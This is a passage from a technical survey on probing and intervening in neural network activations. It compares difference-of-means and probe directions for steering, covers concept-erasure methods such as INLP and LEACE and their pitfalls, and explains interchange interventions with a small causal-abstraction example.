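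In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference of means as a probe and concluded that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested several kinds of probe by reflecting activations across the average along each probe's direction. The difference of means had the largest effect on the output, although the effects in the middle layers were fairly small.

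Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on a larger scale, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they had 144 training examples. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The harmonic mean of the three ratings gave the overall score, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. These are the averages:

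| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC on training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The difference of means and the probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The best direction for steering was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained partly on its effect on the model's output. Distributed alignment search applies the same principle to subspaces for interchange interventions. All the directions tested gave weak control compared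 with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

Detection was also an easy test. A classifier that only counted words, without access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.914. A high AUROC on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, then discarded those that scored poorly on a measure of their effect on the output. The remaining features steered almost as well as a standard method of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Citing Haufe's argument, they also took each feature's direction from the weights the autoencoder uses to rebuild an activation instead of the weights it uses to detect the feature.

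### Directions between the two

The probe's weights and the difference of means are two ends of a range. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along the whole range, given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ makes full use of the noise structure, and a large one ignores it. In the two-coordinate example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(4+\lambda,\ -4)$, which moves from $(1, -1)$ toward $(1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda = 4$, the average variance of the noise per coordinate, the direction is $(2, -1)$ and classifies 84 percent of examples correctly.

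They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger intervention usually has a larger effect on the target, so they compared directions at equal side effects. They set the strength for each direction so that it changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same fixed amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was at least ten times the average variance. The difference of means was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Yet for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the difference of means. A mediocre probing score is therefore a poor reason to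 rule out the difference of means for an intervention.

Geometry explains much of the gap. The best probing directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so most of a push along them went in other directions. Pushing along them also disturbed unrelated text less, but this allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's steering effect from these two quantities alone, and the predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher.

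For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the difference of means, but it had been trained on longer extracts than the steering prompts contained. When both used the same texts, a direction close to the best probe had only 22 to 54 percent of the effect of the difference of means. Matching the texts had the opposite result for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction close to the best probe did 30 percent better than the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had become much less effective. The difference of means is therefore a good default, but researchers should still test it against alternatives. It is unclear how far the truthfulness results extend beyond TruthfulQA, which supplied both the directions and the test questions.

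### Estimating a direction from little data

Researchers with a weak probe often have few examples, so any direction they estimate is less precise. Suppose there are 60 examples per class, and a typical activation lies at a distance $R$ from its class average. The error in the difference of means is then about $R\sqrt{1/60 + 1/60}$, or $0.18R$, long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is mostly at right angles to the true difference. If the true averages are also $0.18R$ apart, the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one. If they are only $0.06R$ apart, the cosine is about 0.32, and most of any push along the estimated direction is at right angles to the true one.

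Researchers can check how noisy the direction is by computing it separately on two halves of the data. If the cosine between the two estimates is close to zero, the direction is mostly noise, and a failed intervention along it provides almost no evidence about the model.

A probe's weights can change substantially even when its accuracy stays nearly the same. Tiwari and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on large weights in a logistic-regression probe for truth. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent. But when they ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their alignment with the probe's weights, the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the probe that had no penalty. An intervention on the top-ranked features would therefore have depended heavily on a setting that barely affected training accuracy.

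### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a different truth probe, which has no such setting. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even when Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had been told to answer deceptively. To find out which parts of its direction affected the model's answers, they proceeded as follows:

1. They scored each of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by how closely its direction aligned with the probe's weights.
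2. They scored each feature again by its gradient, which is how much a tiny change in the feature would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".
3. They formed a shared set from features near the top of both rankings, a probe-only set of the same size from features that ranked high only for the probe, and a random set.
4. They subtracted each set's contribution from the activation at layer 20 and counted how many answers flipped.

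Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, and only 22 of the top 200. Removing the shared features flipped the most answers, but removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more, by 24 percent compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features, averaged over five runs:

| What they removed | Answers flipped (percent) |
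|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features with the largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The features in the second row qualify the claim in the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*. The researchers chose them by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and how active it was, without using the model's answers. Removing them had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction, so this probe did contain good information about what the model used, though this was hard to see from its weights alone. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute little because it is rarely active. Haufe's correction is similar in that it also combines the weights with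 how the data vary.

In a test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The features affected the model's answers, but removing them mainly made it say "False" more often. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task, so the percentages may not hold in other cases.

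### Choosing the layer and the attention head

Intervening at the layer where a probe is most accurate, as researchers often do, can be a mistake, because a concept can remain readable in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their experiment at ten depths, the best AUROC for truthfulness in LLaMA-3.1-8B fell only from 0.960 at layer 14 to 0.937 at layer 28. Over the same layers, the steering effect of the difference of means fell from 0.333 to 0.011. The strongest effect came at layer 10, where the probe was slightly less accurate than at layer 14.

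Steering sentiment, by contrast, still worked well at layer 28. This may be because the effects were measured differently. The sentiment measure looked only at the next word, which late layers influence directly, while the truthfulness measure looked at the probability of whole answers.

Bourrel and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of their speech models. For speaker sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. However, none of the settings they retested reduced the word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Noise could easily change the ranking of layers when the benefits are this small, so the missing correlation in Whisper is only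 weak evidence that probe accuracy is a bad guide to where to steer.

Li and colleagues used probe accuracy to choose which attention heads to steer. The probe on their best head was 83.3 percent accurate, while probes on many others did no better than chance. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) extends this approach on the view that more accurate probes pick better heads. It ranks heads using small neural networks as probes, then steers along a direction computed from averaged activations, because a nonlinear probe provides no single direction. But it also changes which tokens it probes and steers, so an improvement would not show that better probes caused it.

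Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, choose heads by their expected effect on the output. They work with math problems, where it is easy to check answers:

1. At each head, take the difference of means between problems the model answered correctly and incorrectly.
2. Compute what a step in that direction would add to the residual stream.
3. Compare the first tokens of the model's correct and incorrect answers, and find the direction in the residual stream that favors the tokens typical of correct ones.
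4. Score each head by the dot product of the vectors from steps 2 and 3, and steer the eight heads with the highest scores.

Steering the top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, from 40.8 to 45.0 percent. Steering eight random heads from the same part of the model, with the same kind of direction and strength, gave 41.1 percent. On easier problems, steering the top eight heads raised accuracy by 18.7 points, and steering only the top head raised it by 10.0.

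Dutta and colleagues also ran the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 23.6 percent. They take this as evidence against choosing heads by probe accuracy, but their version also steered along the probe's weights, so the direction may have caused the drop. A fair test would use the difference of means at both sets of heads. The same method raised Llama's accuracy on the easier problems from 66.8 to 73.8 percent, so heads chosen by probe accuracy are sometimes useful.

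The COMPASS score measures only a head's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with the head's contribution, so an important head in an early layer could get a low score. The researchers therefore restrict the search to a few layers, and in Llama to only the last one.

The score also favors heads that make the model begin its answer in a particular way. Llama's correct answers tended to start with "To", as in "To find the total", and its incorrect ones with a dollar sign. After steering, the model wrote out a short derivation before answering. Much of the improvement may come from getting the model to show its work, even though the researchers built the direction from correct and incorrect answers.

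Choosing a layer or head by its measured effect also creates the same kind of selection problem as probes do, because the best of many interventions will look good partly by chance. Dutta and colleagues compared groups of layers on 300 problems that they did not use for training or testing. Bourrel and colleagues searched many settings and then reran 22 of them, including some they expected to fail. Only nine reduced errors by an amount clearly distinguishable from zero, and Bourrel and colleagues caution that even the intervals around those nine estimates do not account for the earlier search.

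## Removing the concept and checking that it is gone

A necessity test removes a concept from a model's activations and checks whether the model gets worse at a task. A drop in performance suggests that the model uses the concept for the task, and unchanged performance suggests that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the intervention removed the whole concept and very little else. In some published experiments, the concept was still fully readable after the intervention, and in others the intervention destroyed information that was only correlated with the concept.

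### Iterative nullspace projection

After researchers ablate a probe's direction, a new probe can often read the concept along another one. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, keeps removing directions until new probes fail:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every activation, using the ablation formula. With more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class, and this step removes all of them.
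3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.

INLP can destroy much more than the concept. In the earlier two-coordinate example, $(y+n,\ n)$, removing the first classifier's direction leaves $n + y/2$ in both coordinates. A second classifier can still use their sum to predict $y$, so INLP also removes the direction $(1, 1)$, which leaves $(0, 0)$. This removes both the concept $y$ and $n$, which is noise to the probe but may be essential to the rest of the model.

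### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word in its input, so it was right 94 percent of the time before any removal.

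Removing hundreds of directions may harm a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control. If that did as much damage, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property. As a second control, they tested whether INLP had removed more than the property. They attached a vector for the correct label to each edited activation, retrained the output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

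These are the main results, in percent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
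| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about parts of speech or named entities did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less convincing, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and the random control did nearly as much harm. Giving BERT the correct labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8 percent, so INLP had also removed other information.

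The kinds of errors BERT made are further evidence that it uses parts of speech. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed information about coarse parts of speech from the activations, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". General damage to the activations would be less likely to make BERT put verbs where conjunctions belong.

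Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing that property (p = 0.87). Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare these properties, because always guessing the most common label is right 86 percent of the time for named entities and 11 percent for grammatical relations. The probe's gain over such guessing has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish whether the two are related, and INLP removed far more directions for some properties than for others. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that decodable information can go unused. Probes predicted them about 25 points better than guessing, yet removing them from the last layer did not reduce word accuracy.

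### Removing fewer directions

Later methods aim to remove a concept with a smaller edit. RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for the most damaging choice. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes this as a game between a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_{i} \ell(y_i,\ \theta^\top P h_i)$$

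Training adjusts the classifier to minimize its loss $\ell$ on the labels $y_i$ and the projection to maximize that loss. Removing a single direction was enough to suppress the gender information that linear classifiers could recover.

LEACE needs no search. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The proof covers convex losses, which include the usual ones for training probes. Under these losses, replacing each activation with its class average cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, the classifier then receives the same input for every class, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

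It is therefore enough to make the class averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average activation, $\Delta\mu$ the difference of means and $\Sigma_h$ the covariance matrix. LEACE measures the concept with classifier weights $w$ and subtracts it along the difference of means, so it uses both the filter and the pattern that Haufe and colleagues distinguished. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE subtracts $(y, 0)$ and leaves $(n, n)$, so only the concept is gone. Ablating the difference of means also makes the averages equal, but it leaves $(0, n)$.

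To erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a new classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for negative examples, while for positive examples it is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Both averages are 0, but a positive example scores higher than a negative one two-thirds of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67.

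Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with different removal methods. These are the percentages of words BERT still predicted correctly, from 94.1 before removal:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
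| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses those two. With LEACE, removing any of the three did more harm than random removal. But removing grammatical relations lowered performance by only 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, so most of the damage in the INLP experiment probably came from INLP itself. The LEACE control is also weak, because removing 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT.

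### A concept can survive the ablation of its probe

Many researchers ablate only the probe's direction, without repeating the procedure as INLP does. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the concept in small networks that had to keep track of something as they read a sequence. The three tasks were to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (parity), the current depth of nested brackets, and the result of a series of permutations. Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task, including transformers and Mamba, a type of recurrent model, with four runs of each.

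After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations from the same layer. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 100 percent before and after the ablation. For Mamba on parity, it was 98.7 percent before and 98.8 percent after. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.

An ablation that removes no information can greatly change a model's performance or have no effect on it. Suppose the activation contains the concept twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the concept is still there. Performance doesn't change if the model uses the second, although it depends on the concept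 completely.

Jiang found that ablating the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost a third on the bracket task. On parity and permutations, the networks' accuracy fell by between 0 and 4.9 percent. We can't tell from either result whether the network needed the concept, because the concept was still decodable after ablation in both cases.

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions and measured relative loss, where 0 means no change in task accuracy and 1 means a fall to chance. For parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions produced a loss of at most 0.04. The networks therefore depended on the removed subspace much more than was apparent from the small effects of ablating one direction.

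The pattern was similar in two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while removing matched random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03. The erasure was incomplete, as new probes still scored 54 and 64 percent on average, where chance is 50. Results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Jiang regards the losses as lower bounds on the loss from full erasure, but that would be true only if all the damage came from losing parity.

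Jiang's criticism of ablating single directions applies to ablating a probe's weights, but the theorem behind LEACE shows that it does not apply to ablating the difference of means between two classes. Parity has two classes, so ablating the difference of means would have left linear probes with nothing to learn, apart from sampling error. In the $(y, y)$ example, the difference of means is $(2, 2)$, and ablating it leaves $(0, 0)$. It is unclear how much performance the networks would have lost if Jiang had removed parity with one direction instead of as many as 256.

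Refitting a probe is a quick check, and Jiang suggests two more. The first is to compare the variance of the activations along the chosen direction with their variance along random ones. In the pretrained Mamba, the activations varied about as much along the parity probe's direction as along a random one, so ablating it hardly changed them, and the resulting 0.02 percent loss was uninformative. The second is to make sure that the probe reads the same activations that the ablation edits. Some software returns the last layer's activations only after normalizing them, while the ablation acts on the values before normalization.

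### Damage to correlated features

Removing more directions makes it more likely that the concept is gone, but also that other information has been removed with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, with classifiers that they knew did not use the concept. One classifier detected whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They trained this classifier on data in which the concept never varied, so it could not learn to rely on negation words, and removing the concept should have made no difference.

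They ran INLP on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried. On two datasets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Amnesic probing would have led researchers to conclude that all three classifiers used the concept.

INLP keeps removing directions until a linear probe can no longer predict the concept, which makes it hard to avoid removing features the task needs. Suppose an activation is $(m, p)$, where $m$ is the feature a task requires and $p$ is the concept. Each is 1 or −1, and they agree in 80 percent of examples. The task classifier uses only $m$. INLP first removes $p$, but a new probe can still predict $p$ from $m$ with 80 percent accuracy. INLP therefore removes $m$ as well, which leaves the task classifier with no features to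 use.

LEACE does less damage in this example. It leaves $(m - 0.6p,\ 0)$, whose first coordinate still has the same sign as $m$, so the task classifier makes no mistakes. But when $m$ and $p$ agree, that coordinate is only 0.4 from zero instead of 1, and a little noise could change the answer. The edited feature also depends on $p$, unlike the original.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, even INLP's first probe will give weight to a correlated feature when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. This happens because using the correlated feature widens the gap between the classes. The problem is a greater concern for weak probes, because when the concept's own features predict the labels poorly, other features that correlate with the labels can improve the probe more.

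Removing random directions as a control does not guard against this problem, because they are unlikely to line up with the correlated feature. The control in which Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels would help more. In the example, restoring $p$ would bring accuracy back only to 80 percent, which would suggest that INLP had removed something else. It is better to prevent the problem by balancing the data so that the concept is independent of the features most likely to matter for the task.

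### Measuring completeness and specificity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring both kinds of failure directly. They use validation probes that play no part in the intervention to measure the target concept and another property that should stay the same. They train these probes on data in which the two properties are independent.

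Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to what the intervention should produce. After removal, a probe for a concept with $k$ possible values should give them equal probabilities, written $U$. If its actual probabilities are $\hat{P}$, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U)$$

where $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 and "plural" 0.2, then $\delta$ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4.

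A counterfactual edit changes the concept to another value instead of removing it. The goal $P^*$ is then a probability of 1 for the new value, and completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Specificity compares the probe's probabilities for the other property before the edit, $Q$, with those after it, $\hat{Q}$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and specificity, so an edit that changes nothing scores zero despite perfect specificity.

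They applied these measures to BERT, which had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun, "keys". These are the last-layer results for each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
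| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of erasing its position. That change alone raised completeness from 0.33 to 1. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable. More reliable edits tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

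Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because no real sentence corresponds to its result. Changing "boy" to "boys" in a sentence gives another ordinary sentence, but English has no noun without a number. They conclude that the most serious objections to intervening with probes, including those of Kumar and colleagues, apply mainly to removal.

The low completeness scores may partly come from how completeness is measured. Canby and colleagues did not retrain their validation probes on edited activations. Suppose an edit removes every trace of grammatical number, but the probe, unfamiliar with such activations, always gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. Completeness would be only 0.2, although nobody could recover number from the edited activations. A probe retrained on those activations would show that the information was gone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that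 counterfactual edits do what researchers intend more often than removal does, but weaker evidence that removal leaves most of the concept in place.

Counterfactual edits can also change a lot besides the target concept. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) tested AlterRep on the same kind of sentence in newer models. Completeness was at least 0.95 in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but specificity was 0.65 in the former and only 0.32 in the latter.

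### Later layers can rebuild the concept

A concept completely removed from one layer may reappear in the next. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from one layer. A refitted probe's R² fell from 0.90 to almost exactly zero. After the next layer's attention step, R² was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. The network evidently recomputed the measure from information that LEACE left behind.

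Erasing spatial extent also made redshift harder to decode, and this side effect lasted longer than the intended one. The score for redshift fell by 0.105 at first and was still 0.054 lower at the end of the encoder, where the score for spatial extent was only 0.023 lower. If the network's predictions had changed, the loss of redshift information could have been the cause.

Elazar and colleagues saw similar recovery in BERT. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network, the probes scored 17 to 46 points below normal.

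Researchers can respond by erasing the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Each erasure changes the next layer's input, so they work through the layers in order, fitting LEACE to each layer's activations after editing the earlier layers. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting words by their frequency alone, so the scrubbing probably did more than remove information about parts of speech.

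### Compensation by other components

A model's behavior can also survive an ablation because other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair requires no special response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict, and many later components counteracted those neurons in proportion to their signal.

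For example, suppose a neuron adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds to the neuron's signal by subtracting 4. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 6. The drop is smaller than 10 because the later component no longer subtracts its 4 points, which can be mistaken for that component repairing part of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the signal in steps. They write a later component's contribution as

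$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the neuron's normal signal, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for components that push back. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, as one would expect if the components respond in proportion and do not switch on when something breaks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that later layers correct earlier ones in ordinary runs without any ablation.

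Other components may matter only once the main ones are gone. If two components can each do the job, ablating either one changes little, even though the model needs at least one of them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing the main components and ranking the others by how much more damage their ablation does after that removal. In GPT-2, this method found backup attention heads that earlier researchers had documented in a task that requires identifying which person a sentence refers to. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this task followed their proportional rule, which suggests that at least some apparent backups are active all along. Either way, ablating one component can make it look less important than it is.

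### Interpreting a null result

When an ablation does not change behavior, what researchers can conclude depends on where the concept can still be decoded:

| Result of probes after the ablation | What unchanged behavior supports |
|---|---|
| A refitted linear probe still reads the concept at the same layer | The model does not depend on the removed direction |
| Linear probes fail at that layer, but a nonlinear probe succeeds | The model does not need the concept in linear form at that layer |
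| Probes fail at that layer but succeed at a later one | The model does not need that layer's copy, because it can rebuild the concept |
| Linear and nonlinear probes fail at that layer and all later ones | The model probably does not need the concept after that layer for this behavior, on inputs like those tested |

Even if the last conclusion holds, the model may have used the concept in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested this to explain why removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm. When they hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's accuracy fell, though not by much for phrase starts.

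The test also has to be large enough to detect an effect. If an ablation changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3 percent. The refit check is also harder to interpret for a weak probe, because the probe's AUROC is close to chance even before the ablation. Suppose the original probe had an AUROC of 0.60 on 60 positive and 60 negative examples, and a refitted probe scores 0.55. The standard error is about 0.05, so the new score is compatible with both complete removal and no removal.

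Ruling out nonlinear forms of the concept is harder still. Suppose one coordinate, $a$, is randomly 1 or −1, and another is $a \cdot y$. Both average zero whatever the value of $y$, so no linear probe can learn the concept and LEACE has nothing to remove. A network can still recover $y$ by multiplying the two. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* extends the game behind RLACE to nonlinear classifiers, but Jiang notes that its protection against one kind of classifier did not carry over to another. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

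In one of Jiang's parity runs, INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer of a small Mamba network, after which a new linear probe scored 51.4 percent, close to chance. The network still solved the task as well as before. It had almost no computation left after that layer to rebuild parity, so the edited activations probably still contained it in a form that the probe could not read.

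## Swapping internal states to test for a causal role

Interchange interventions, or swaps, allow a more demanding test than removal because researchers must predict which output should appear, not just that performance should fall. They copy part of an internal state from one run into another. The copied part comes from a real run, but its combination with the rest of the state may be new.

### A small example of causal abstraction

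Suppose a network receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. Someone proposes that it works as follows:

1. Check whether the first two digits are equal.
2. Check whether the last two digits are equal.
3. Answer yes if the two checks have the same result, and no otherwise.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm like this correctly describes a more complicated system. Roughly, the description is correct if changing a step of the algorithm has the same result as making the matching change inside the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the same algorithm as an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

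Here is a simplified version of their network, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$$

The network answers yes when $y = 0$. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold the result of the check on the first two digits, since both are 0 exactly when those digits are equal.

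To test this, we choose a base input, 0011, and a source input, 1001. We run the network on the base input but give $h_1$ and $h_2$ the values they had on the source input:

| Run | First two digits | Last two digits | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0011 | equal | equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| Source, 1001 | different | different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes |
| Base with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | different | equal | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |

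The algorithm predicts that the network will output "no" after this interchange intervention, and it does. Both inputs produce "yes" on their own, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source input's answer.

The same swap rules out an alternative algorithm that compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth. That algorithm gives the same answers as the original on all 16 inputs, so ordinary testing can't distinguish the two. But if $h_1$ and $h_2$ held the comparison of the first and third digits, the swap should have changed nothing, because those digits differ in both inputs.

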